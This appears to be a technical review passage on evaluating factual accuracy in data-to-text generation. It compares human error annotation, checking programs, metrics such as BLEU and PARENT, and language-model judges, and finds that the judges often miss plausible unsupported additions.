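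A model that scores higher on artificial errors can agree less with human ratings. Qwen3 14B did slightly better than the 8B version on the artificial WebNLG errors. But when Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared F1 scores with the human ratings collected by Soto Martinez and colleagues, the rank correlation was 0.70 for the 14B model and 0.90 for the 8B model. They suggest that the larger model may have learned more about how the artificial errors were made. That is plausible, but the comparison is not very precise because the ratings cover only 50 texts per language.

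### Claims that need a calculation

Some claims don't correspond to any single record. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, studied statements with words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". Each statement concerns a set of rows *R*, such as patients over 60, and a set *S* with some property, such as high cholesterol. The usual meaning of "most" is

$$\text{most}(R, S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}\,|R|$$

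"All" requires every member of *R* to be in *S*, "some" requires at least one, and "no" requires none.

One of their tables lists 15 invented patients, and a model wrote that most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200. These are the relevant rows:

| Age | 62 | 68 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 223 | 198 | 178 | 233 | 245 | 179 |

Three of the six patients have cholesterol above 200, which is half rather than most, so the statement is false. A program can check this by selecting the rows and counting them. It can check claims about averages in a similar way. In the full table, smokers have a mean age of 52.8 and non-smokers 54.0, so "On average, the smokers are younger" is true.

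Eida and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to create 100 tables of 15 rows each. Four open-weight models each wrote 20 statements per table, along with a Python function to test each statement. When writing the functions, the models had access to the column headings but not the values. The researchers ran the functions on the tables and had people check the results for 30 tables per model, or 2,400 statements in total.

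The programs agreed with the human annotators on 91.2% of the statements. They rejected 172 statements that the annotators considered true, and accepted 39 that the annotators considered false. The published percentages imply these counts for each model:

| Model | True statements | Wrongly rejected | False statements | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 338 | 90 | 262 | 32 |
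| Llama 3.1 70B | 452 | 46 | 148 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 554 | 22 | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 579 | 14 | 21 | 1 |

With the largest model, the programs accepted only one of the 21 false statements, but 14 of the 34 statements they rejected were true. When a system makes few errors, false alarms make up many of the warnings even if their rate is low, so a person should review rejected statements before anyone deletes them.

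Running a program ensures the arithmetic is right, but not that the program tests the right claim. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that most employees had a performance rating of at least 4.0. Its program rejected this because one employee had 3.8, which would refute "all" but not "most". Another program searched for a corn farm that used less than 645 kg of fertiliser, found one that used 611 kg, and reported it as a violation.

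Using the same model to write the text and the programs that check it is also risky. If the model treats "most" as including exactly half, it may write a false statement and then a program that confirms it. Having a different model write the programs would reduce this risk.

The method checks only the statements it receives, so it would not detect that the Blue Spice text leaves out the pub. A program also cannot look up the claim about children, because the data have no attribute for it. It should report the claim as unsupported rather than false, since "false" would suggest that the data contradict it.

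A statement can also pass the test and still mislead. GPT-OSS 120B wrote that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 70 had arthritis, which is true, but the table has only one such patient. The program accepted the statement, but its explanation included the number of patients, so a reader of the explanation could spot the problem.

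## Human annotators and language-model judges

Researchers test automatic checks by comparing their results with human judgements. If a program finds an error that the annotators missed, the test counts the program's correct finding as a mistake, so the quality of the annotation limits what the test can show.

### Marking errors in basketball reports

Thomson and Reiter designed their protocol for texts of several hundred words. Three annotators separately mark every error in each text, assign it to one of six categories and supply a correction. The researchers then merge the three sets of annotations and keep the errors that a majority marked.

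Annotators compare the report with the real world, not with the input data. Suppose the data contain nothing about the next game, and a report says the Suns will play away against the Boston Celtics. This is a hallucination, but annotators mark it as an error only if the Suns are actually playing someone else or somewhere else. Thomson and Reiter think this protocol is closer to what users want. It is also easier for basketball fans, who can check facts on their usual websites without knowing what data each system received. But a lucky guess counts as correct, so the error count is not exactly a count of hallucinations.

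Some errors have more than one possible correction. If a report credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds, either the name is wrong or both numbers are. Annotators are told to choose the correction with the fewest changes, so they count this as one wrong name.

To find careful annotators, the researchers gave eighteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, a qualifying test that required them to find at least 70% of the known errors in a report. Ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three earned about $20 an hour and needed roughly 25 minutes per report. Each report cost about $30 in total and took half an hour of the researchers' time.

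In 21 reports they found these errors:

| Category | Example | Errors | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 59 points in the first half instead of 46 | 184 | 124 |
| Name | Monday instead of Wednesday | 105 | 75 |
| Word | a "strong" first half that was weak | 80 | 29 |
| Context | a player seems to be on the other team | 19 | 7 |
| Not checkable | a player's average for the season so far | 6 | 1 |
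| Other | nonsense | 3 | 1 |
| No majority | | 21 | 0 |

Fleiss' kappa for the type of error was 0.79, after the researchers corrected annotations that broke the guidelines. This is high, but all three annotators agreed on only 237 of the 418 errors, or 57%. When they disagreed, usually one of them had left the error unmarked, and Thomson and Reiter think most of these were oversights. This happened with 103 of the 397 errors that had a majority category, so each annotator missed about 9% of them on average. The real share is probably higher, because an error that only one annotator noticed would not be on the final list.

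Thomson and Reiter used the annotated reports to test an extended version of Wiseman and colleagues' fact extractor. It found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it cannot detect the other types. Earlier papers had used this kind of extractor to report accuracy above 90%, and those figures now look like weak evidence of accuracy.

### The 2021 shared task

In *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) describe a shared task to develop cheaper methods of finding errors. Three annotators used the same protocol to mark errors in 90 reports, 30 from each of three neural systems. Four teams received 60 of these reports for development, then had to find the 622 errors in the other 30.

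The best automatic entry came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University (Charles-UPF). It used rules to write true sentences from the game data and selected those most similar to each sentence in the report. A language model then compared the report sentence with the selected sentences and marked the errors. The National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL) combined rules with a classifier and was the only team to use the human-written reference reports. Laval University entered software that highlights suspicious words, once on its own and once as an aid for one human annotator.

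The table gives each method's recall (the share of known errors it found), followed by its precision (the share of its reported errors that were known errors).

| Error type | Laval, with annotator | Charles-UPF | NIJL | Laval, software only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 92% / 94% | 75% / 85% | 36% / 97% | 59% / 79% |
| Number | 86% / 88% | 78% / 75% | 70% / 42% | 44% / 35% |
| Word | 68% / 73% | 51% / 48% | 35% / 30% | 36% / 14% |
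| Context | 75% / 40% | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – |
| Not checkable | 24% / 39% | 0% / – | 0% / – | 50% / 19% |
| All errors | 84% / 88% | 69% / 76% | 52% / 49% | 50% / 33% |

The fourth team, Eurecom, turned claims into database queries. It concentrated on numbers and found only 8% of all errors.

One annotator with software came fairly close to the result of three annotators and worked much faster. The task did not include an annotator working without the software's highlights, so it is unclear how much they helped. For uncheckable statements, the software alone had higher recall than the software and annotator together, so the annotator apparently dismissed some correct warnings.

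No automatic entry found any context errors. The Charles-UPF program checked one sentence at a time, so it could not detect when two neighbouring sentences together implied that a player was on the wrong team.

All the automatic entries missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, including a claim that the Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen were in statements that someone was the "only other" player to reach a certain total. To check one of these, a program has to identify who else reached the total and whom the report has already mentioned. The remaining errors either required data from other games to check or misdescribed a group of players.

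Thomson and Reiter warn that such errors may make up a larger share of the total as systems stop making simple ones. Today's language models would probably detect many of the errors that the 2021 entries missed.

### Marking errors or rating the whole text

Marking individual errors helps developers see what to fix, because it shows differences between systems that a single accuracy rating would hide. In the 60 development reports, the newest of the three systems made 5.5 number errors per report, compared with 7.9 and 10.4 for the other two. But it made more context errors, with 1.7 per report compared with 0.6 and 0.3.

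Rating whole texts is quicker, so researchers can cover far more of them. For the 2024 GEM shared task, Sedoc and colleagues collected 62,756 human ratings of 8,280 English texts. The ratings covered grammar, fluency, omissions and additions. But a rating of 5 out of 7 for additions doesn't show which statement lacks support, and two raters can choose 5 for different reasons.

Human raters may also let one quality of a text influence their judgement of another. Sedoc and colleagues gave four language models the same instructions as the human raters. The models tended to rank the rule-based system RDFpyrealb higher for accuracy than people did. They also ranked WebNLG's human-written texts third of eight for avoiding omissions, while people ranked them sixth. People had rated both sets of texts low for fluency, and Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the clumsy wording may have led people to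 give them lower accuracy ratings.

This is plausible, but the models were also very lenient. On English texts about WebNLG-style data, people's average ratings for omissions ranged from 4.59 to 5.75, and the models' from 5.71 to 6.81. So an average rating of 6 from a model is not equivalent to a 6 from people, even when their rankings are similar.

### Why agreement is higher for averages

Two annotators can agree on which systems are worst while marking quite different words. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, crowdworkers and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the words as errors. Only 6.3% of the words received the same error label from both, so about 70% of the words each one marked did not get the same label from the other. If the two had marked words independently, about 1.8% of the words would have matched, so their markings were related, but only weakly.

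Some of the differences are trivial. For example, one annotator may mark "5000 mAh" as the error and another may mark "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". The crowdworkers also worked fast, taking a median of 47 minutes for 20 texts.

The same pattern appears in newer work by Song and colleagues, who used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges with the same four error categories. Three of the researchers also marked errors in 240 texts by hand. The table gives correlations, except in the last row, which gives Krippendorff's alpha.

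| Comparison | Words or tokens | Whole texts | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers and GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Two crowdworkers | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Three researchers (alpha) | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The averages are for types of data in the first two rows and for systems in the last two.

Agreement rises because random differences cancel out. Take a simple model in which all texts from a system have the same true number of errors. Let *V* be the variance of this number between systems, and *N* the variance of a judge's random error on a single text. If two judges each average their counts over *n* texts per system, the expected correlation between their averages is

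$$r = \frac{V}{V + N/n}$$

If *N* is nine times *V*, the correlation is 0.10 with one text per system and 0.92 with 100. Two judges can therefore agree closely on which system is better even if their judgments are nearly useless for deciding whether to publish a particular text.

Averaging removes only random error, so it does not help if a judge regularly overlooks one kind of mistake. In the formula, a large *V* also raises the correlation for any judge. In Kasner and Dušek's study, weather forecasts had so many more errors than descriptions of Wikidata entities that almost any judge would notice the difference, so a correlation of 0.93 does not show that GPT-4 could rank two similar systems.

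Annotations of some error categories remain unreliable even when averaged for each system. Song and colleagues' human annotators had an agreement on these averages of 0.81 for incorrect facts, 0.50 for uncheckable ones and −0.07 for misleading ones. Showing that one system makes fewer misleading statements than another therefore requires much better evidence than one set of annotations.

### Prompting a language-model judge

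Song and colleagues gave their judges the data, the text, definitions of the four error categories and a worked example. In the example, the text gives an actor's birth year as 1991 instead of 1981 and says she "used to be a popular Indian television actor". The prompt labels the year as incorrect, "popular" and "Indian" as not checkable, and "used to be" as misleading because it suggests she is no longer alive.

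For each error, the judge returns a reason, the exact words and a category number. A program can then find the words in the text. Kasner and Dušek had used a similar format with GPT-4 and had the impression that asking for the reason first made the annotations more precise.

In the prompt, Song and colleagues also tell the judge to accept rounded values and small spelling differences, and to ignore omissions. A text that left out half the data could therefore get a perfect result, so they measured coverage with a separate prompt. The main evaluation cost about $500, largely because every request to either judge included all the input data. Human annotators are still more expensive, costing about ten times as much as GPT-4 in Kasner and Dušek's study.

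Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with people on a sample of texts. GPT-5.1's averages for systems correlated above 0.90 with those of Song and colleagues' annotators, but the sample covered only four systems. Song and colleagues had also used GPT-5.1's own annotations to choose texts with each type of error, so the sample may contain few errors of a kind that GPT-5.1 overlooks.

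### Comparing 29 methods with human ratings

Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested 29 methods on two datasets. One was a random sample of 100 pairs of triples and text from the 2017 WebNLG challenge. The other had 100 pairs about people and cities, newly created so that none of the methods could have seen them in training. Three people rated each text on a three-point scale for how correctly it represented the triples.

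Every method compared the generated text directly with the input triples instead of a reference text, which is an unusual use of BLEU and similar scores. The triple "Susan Helms | mission | STS 78" shares names with the sentence "Susan Helms participated in mission STS 78", but the triple doesn't contain "participated in", and few of its longer word sequences match.

The researchers ran each method on the raw triples and again after replacing the triples' special characters with spaces. The table gives correlations with the human ratings for some of the methods.

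| Method | WebNLG, raw | WebNLG, cleaned | New data, raw | New data, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0.127 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.309 | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.387 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.097 | 0.127 |
| SBERT | 0.507 | 0.582 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| Three LLM judges, combined | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |

ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words, and ROUGE-2 measures overlap in word pairs. SBERT turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. The combined judge averages the ratings of Command-r-plus, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B.

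The word-overlap scores did badly on both datasets. BLEU did better on the same WebNLG challenge when it had references, because a reference sentence resembles a generated sentence much more closely than a triple does.

The best correlations were 0.635 for the combined judge on WebNLG and 0.733 for BLEURT on the new data. A correlation of 0.733 means that the scores account for about 54% of the variation in the ratings. With only 100 texts, a measured correlation of 0.635 is consistent with a true value from about 0.50 to 0.74, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain. The three judges are old, and stronger models might do better.

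Worryingly, replacing a few special characters reduced the combined judge's correlation on WebNLG from 0.635 to 0.367. Huidrom and colleagues think the models were trained on this dataset, and that the clean-up made it harder for them to recognise which triples and text belonged together. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the fact that the clean-up had little effect on the combined judge with the new data. If it is right, some of the 0.635 came from memorisation rather than from checking the facts.

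### Choosing a judge

Kochelka and colleagues needed a judge for 102,492 texts in four languages. They prompted it to rate each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5, list the triples the text had expressed wrongly and add a short comment. They left the triples out of a separate prompt for fluency so that factual errors would not influence the rating.

They rated 540 texts themselves, without seeing which model had written each one. Most texts from good models would have earned a 5, so they included many that an early version of the judge had scored lower. They then revised the judge's prompt repeatedly, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, until its ratings came closer to their own. After fixing the prompt, they rated another 108 texts as a held-out test.

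They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of texts that people rate *i* and the judge rates *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

A disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 texts | Same rating, 540 texts | Weighted kappa, 108 texts | Same rating, 108 texts |
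|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 67.6% | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 66.7% | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 65.7% | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 65.4% | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 54.8% | 0.350 | 48.1% |

Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the annotators but was too expensive for the full set, so the researchers chose Kimi K3. DeepSeek agreed least, even though they had tuned the prompt for it, and its agreement fell sharply on the held-out texts. The human ratings have weaknesses too. Each text has only one final rating, and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, although they all knew the related languages Czech and Slovak.

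### A bias that average agreement can hide

The main result, the drop in faithfulness with counterfactual data, depended heavily on the choice of judge. The drop was 0.049 points with Kimi and 0.177 with DeepSeek. The larger drop would have looked like clear evidence that models resist false data.

This was hard to detect from DeepSeek's overall agreement with the human ratings. On the 540 texts, 80.9% of its ratings were within one point of the human rating, but a small bias hardly affects such a figure. Suppose a judge wrongly takes one point off one in eight counterfactual texts and rates factual texts correctly. If half the sample is counterfactual, only one rating in sixteen changes, yet the judge's average ratings for the two conditions would differ by 0.125 when there is no real difference.

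Kimi had this problem too. On the texts that people had also rated, its ratings were too favorable by 0.35 points for factual data but only 0.16 for counterfactual data. The difference of 0.19 is almost four times the effect measured with Kimi's ratings. It can't simply be subtracted from that effect, because the texts rated by people were unusually difficult and, with 216 texts per condition, the difference is uncertain by more than 0.1 points. But it means the true effect could be zero.

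Kochelka and colleagues also told the judges which kind of data each text came from. DeepSeek's ratings rose by 0.148 points on average, and by 0.25 for counterfactual texts, while its agreement with people fell. Kimi's ratings rose by only 0.050, about as much as expected from rerunning the judge. DeepSeek may therefore have been marking down some texts because their data looked false. But neither judge was harsher than the annotators on sentences that it classified as counterfactual, so the cause remains unclear.

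The same kind of bias could distort other comparisons, such as between a fluent system and a clumsy one if the judge rates fluent text too highly. Researchers can check for it by averaging the difference between the judge's ratings and people's separately for each system or condition. To detect a bias as small as 0.05 points, they would need human ratings for well over a thousand texts per condition, so with smaller samples it is safer not to draw conclusions from differences of that size.

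## What current systems get wrong, and which scores show it

A judge that overlooks one kind of error can distort a comparison even if it treats every system alike. Researchers can check for this using a benchmark published in October 2026 by Priyanka and colleagues, who applied BLEU, PARENT, two language-model judges and human annotation to the same systems.

### The same texts, ranked differently

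They compared six systems. Two were fine-tuned models: T5-large, a common baseline for turning graphs into text, and the newer T5-Gemma2. The other four were GPT-5 mini, Gemma-4-31B, Granite-4.2-30B and Nemotron-3-Ultra, the largest open model in the test at 550 billion parameters. Each of these four received a prompt with three worked examples. The researchers turned off the prompted models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum, so these models might do better in ordinary use.

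The test data came from WebNLG 2017, WebNLG 2020 and DART. DART includes the WebNLG 2017 data and WebNLG 2020 extends it, so similar results on all three are not independent confirmation.

The judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, saw the graph and the text but no reference. They answered three yes-or-no questions about faithfulness:

1. Does the graph support every fact in the text?
2. Are all names, values and numbers correct?
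3. Are all relations correct, with none reversed or contradicted?

The prompt included an example of each error. One graph gives the country of the novel *A Loyal Character Dancer* but not its language, so "published in English" fails the first question. Calling the novel "The Loyal Character Dancers" fails the second. "A Severed Wasp is the author of Madeleine L'Engle" fails the third, because L'Engle wrote the book. To measure coverage, the judges decided for each triple whether the text describes it.

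These are the results on WebNLG 2017, in order of BLEU score. A text counts as unfaithful if it failed at least one of the three questions.

| System | BLEU | PARENT | Unfaithful (DeepSeek) | Unfaithful (GLM) | Coverage (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 58.6 | 0.693 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 0.956 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 55.5 | 0.669 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0.991 |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 55.4 | 0.652 | 23.2% | 16.4% | 0.954 |
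| Gemma-4-31B | 53.7 | 0.667 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 0.992 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 52.9 | 0.664 | 9.7% | 5.3% | 0.989 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.9 | 0.649 | 9.2% | 3.4% | 0.992 |

T5-large has the best BLEU and PARENT scores, but DeepSeek found almost four times as many unfaithful texts from it as from Gemma. Many of T5-large's failures were severe. DeepSeek answered "no" to all three questions for 146 T5-large texts and 23 Gemma texts.

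PARENT checks words against the graph as well as the reference, yet it ranks the systems much as BLEU does. Within each system's outputs, the reference-based scores correlated only weakly with DeepSeek's faithfulness score, between 0.06 and 0.36.

Fine-tuning probably raises T5-large's BLEU score by teaching the model how WebNLG's writers word their sentences. GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", which is correct but shares no three-word sequence with any of the three references, one of which is "The language in Austria is Austrian German."

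T5-large's lead was smaller on the other datasets. On WebNLG 2020, Gemma was slightly ahead on BLEU and PARENT, and on DART three systems tied for the best PARENT score. But both judges rated all four prompted models as more faithful than both fine-tuned models on every dataset.

### What the human annotation found

One researcher then annotated the texts that T5-large and Nemotron wrote about 110 of the WebNLG 2017 graphs. A second researcher reviewed every error the annotator marked and every error that only a judge reported, and made the final decision on each.

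| Texts out of 110 | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 14 | 9 |
| with a wrong name, value or relation | 10 | 0 |
| with a plausible unsupported addition | 3 | 9 |
| Missing at least one triple | 11 | 1 |
| Flagged as unfaithful by DeepSeek | 21 | 6 |
| of these, correctly | 11 | 1 |
| Flagged as unfaithful by GLM | 14 | 2 |
| of these, correctly | 11 | 0 |

The paper's breakdown by type accounts for only 13 of T5-large's 14 unfaithful texts.

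The difference between 14 and 9 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.36), but the two systems made different kinds of error. T5-large mostly got names, values or relations wrong. Nemotron never did in this sample, and a split of ten to zero would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.002 by a sign test). All nine of Nemotron's unfaithful texts added something plausible that the graph did not state. Whether Nemotron adds more than T5-large is less certain. If the twelve additions, nine by Nemotron and three by T5-large, concerned twelve different graphs, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

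The judges were good at finding wrong names and relations. DeepSeek gave the right answer to the relevant question in all ten cases, and GLM in eight. But they flagged only one of the twelve plausible additions.

DeepSeek and GLM were also good at finding omissions. DeepSeek found 10 of the 11 T5-large texts with a missing triple, and GLM found 9. Both found Nemotron's only omission.

A judge can flag about the right number of texts and still flag the wrong ones. GLM flagged 14 of T5-large's texts, as many as were unfaithful, but three of its flags were wrong and it missed three unfaithful texts. DeepSeek flagged 8.5% of Nemotron's texts on the full test set, close to the 8.2% that human annotators found unfaithful in the sample. Yet in that sample, five of DeepSeek's six flags were wrong and it missed eight of the nine unfaithful texts.

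### What the judges' ranking measures

Priyanka and colleagues conclude that the judges' faithfulness scores should be read as rates of contradictions and corrupted names. By that measure, the prompted models are clearly better. The scores do not show which system hallucinates least overall, because they largely leave out additions, the only kind of hallucination found in Nemotron's texts.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the share of a system's texts with a wrong name, value or relation, and *a* the share whose only error is a plausible addition. If a judge detects a proportion *d*ₕ of the first group and *d*ₐ of the second, and wrongly flags a share *f* of all texts, it will report a failure rate of

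$$r = d_h h + d_a a + f$$

For DeepSeek, the sample suggests that *d*ₕ is close to 1 and *d*ₐ is about 1/12. If a system started adding plausible details to another 8% of its texts, *r* would rise by less than one percentage point. A developer using this judge to compare models could choose one that corrupts fewer names but invents more details, and see only the improvement in names.

Gemma's failure rate of 4.5% may therefore be too low or too high. Nobody annotated its texts, so we don't know how often it makes additions.

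These estimates are rough. With one detection in twelve, the true detection rate could be as high as 38%. The 110 graphs are a small part of the 1,862 in the test set, and a single annotator decided how much inference to allow. The count also excludes errors that the annotator and both judges missed. The judges were fast models with their reasoning turned off, so stronger judges might do better.

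The second researcher also saw the judges' explanations, which may have influenced the final decisions. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used a similar procedure for news summaries, showing two adjudicators the reasons that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for their verdicts. When the models agreed with each other but not with the original human label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on another. The models may often have been right, but because both adjudicators saw the explanations, the study can't show how much the explanations influenced them.

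In Priyanka and colleagues' annotation, such an influence would probably make the judges look better than they are. An adjudicator who trusted the explanations would be more likely to accept a judge's false alarm, or to drop an addition that both judges had missed. This procedure is therefore unlikely to have caused the judges' failure to detect additions.

### Longer inputs

A text about five triples has more chances to go wrong than a text about one. If each triple independently caused an error with probability *p*, the share of texts about *k* triples with at least one error would be

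$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table compares DeepSeek's failure rates on WebNLG 2017 with this formula, using each system's rate for single triples as *p*.

| System | 1 triple | 3 triples | 5 triples | 5 triples, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 4.6% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 4.6% | 21.5% | 30.9% | 21.0% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.7% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 17.2% |
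| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2.6% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 9.6% |

The fine-tuned models' failure rates grew faster than the formula predicts, so longer inputs also made them less reliable per triple. The prompted models' rates grew about as fast as predicted or more slowly. The share of T5-large's texts missing a triple rose from 5.4% for inputs of two triples to 34.3% for inputs of five, while Nemotron's share rose from 1.4% to 6.8%.

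These figures include the judge's false alarms and leave out most plausible additions, so they don't show whether additions also become more common with longer inputs. The data stop at seven triples, and only 45 graphs have six or seven.

In *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*, Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025) collected 537 sets of 8 to 69 triples about cities and people from DBpedia and had several systems write texts from them in English and Irish. For evaluation, they chose 21 sets, averaging 35 triples, and had a person write a text for each. Two language models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the system and human texts for these sets from 1 to 7.

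Ratings for the larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell only moderately as the inputs grew. But these models were rated lower for avoiding additions than for avoiding omissions, even though the prompt for the English texts prohibited outside information and inferences. Avoiding additions was also the only criterion on which the human-written texts and a rule-based system matched or beat the larger models in both languages. Claude's English texts averaged 315 words and GPT-4.1's 279, while the human-written ones averaged 191. Some of the extra words may be unsupported details, but the study did not check this.

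No humans evaluated the texts, and Claude rated its own. The researchers did test the judges by removing the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences from the human-written texts, and the ratings for omissions fell accordingly. This shows that the judges can detect missing content, but the test did not cover additions. If these judges also overlook plausible additions, then additions are a worse problem for the larger models than the ratings suggest.

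### Does GEM 2024 show the same pattern?

For the 2024 GEM shared task, Sedoc and colleagues had people and four language models rate the same texts, which allows a partial check. The table gives the average English ratings, from 1 to 7, for the six systems that generated texts for all six datasets. Higher ratings mean fewer omissions or additions.

| System | Omissions, people | Omissions, models | Additions, people | Additions, models | Fluency, people |
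|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.89 | 6.85 | 5.66 | 6.80 | 5.98 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.58 | 6.57 | 5.60 | 6.83 | 5.78 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.57 | 6.78 | 5.24 | 6.73 | 4.60 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.43 | 6.56 | 5.31 | 6.74 | 5.75 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.73 | 6.19 | 4.56 | 6.60 | 5.23 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.47 | 5.46 | 4.31 | 5.92 | 5.07 |

The models rated more leniently than people did, especially on additions. Their ratings averaged 1.1 points higher for omissions and 1.5 points higher for additions, and the gap was larger for additions with every system. This is consistent with the models also missing many additions.

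Even so, the model judges ranked the systems almost exactly as people did, swapping only one adjacent pair on each criterion. In this competition, the systems that omitted the most generally also added the most, so a judge could rank them nearly correctly on additions by noticing other errors. That would not work for comparing T5-large with Nemotron, because one made more errors that the judges could detect and the other made more that they could not.

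GEM provides less evidence about whether prompted models make more additions. SaarLST, which Jobanputra and Demberg (2025) describe as prompting a model with retrieved examples, had the best human rating for additions, and the fine-tuned OSU-CompLing had one of the worst. But the scale does not distinguish a plausible extra detail from a corrupted name, so these ratings can't confirm or rule out the difference that Priyanka and colleagues found.

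BLEU's rankings of these systems were closer to people's rankings for fluency and grammar than to their rankings for omissions and additions. People rated RDFpyrealb, which uses only rules, the least fluent of the six systems, but it was statistically tied for second place on omissions.

The same ratings also test how systems handle false data. SaarLST's average rating for additions fell from 5.88 with factual data to 5.33 with counterfactual data. Ratings for the other systems that use neural models fell by 0.28 to 0.57 points, while RDFpyrealb's fell by only 0.08. If raters had just marked down statements they knew to be false, RDFpyrealb should have lost about as much as the others. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the neural models. These were much smaller and older than the best models Kochelka and colleagues tested.

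### Fine-tuning, harder data and newer models

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), an earlier comparison, found that a prompted model produced fewer facts unsupported by the data than both a fine-tuned BART model and a rule-based system. Annotators counted small errors, such as misspelled names, separately. This result does not necessarily conflict with those for Nemotron, because a wrong relation would also count as an unsupported fact, and T5-large made many more errors of that kind.

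*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* provides some further evidence, from a hand-checked sample, that fine-tuning can lead to wrong names. After fine-tuning, 40% of LLaDA's texts substituted a wrong entity, and the share judged faithful fell from 47% to 27%. Each figure is based on only 30 texts, so the drop in faithfulness could be due to chance.

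But fine-tuned models do not always make more errors. In Santillana's Formula 1 tests, fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of about 0.97 in English, better than any of the large prompted models. They were trained on explanations written from templates, which state the same facts that the evaluation checks for. Santillana warns that the models may only be imitating these templates, so they might do much worse on other kinds of explanation.

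The large models had more trouble with race data than with small graphs. In English, about one in ten of Claude Sonnet 4.6's checked claims were not supported by the data (precision 0.90), as were about one in seven of GPT-5.5's (0.86). GPT-5.5 also covered only 53% of the relevant facts. Some errors directly contradicted the data. For example, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that Max Verstappen had failed to gain on George Russell through the timing of a tyre change, although the data recorded the attempt as a success. Stronger models released since these tests in mid-2026 probably make fewer such errors.

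Open-ended tasks were harder still. When summarising a whole race, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.42. Many of its claims were narrative details that could not be confirmed from the data.

Tasks that require calculation lead to a different kind of error: false statements about things that are in the table. When Eida and colleagues asked models for statements about "all" or "most" rows of a table, at least 99.5% of each model's statements referred only to things in the table. But according to the checking programs, only 48.7% of the statements from Llama 3.1 8B were true, compared with more than 90% of those from the larger GPT-OSS 120B. A check for outside information alone would have given the two models almost the same score.
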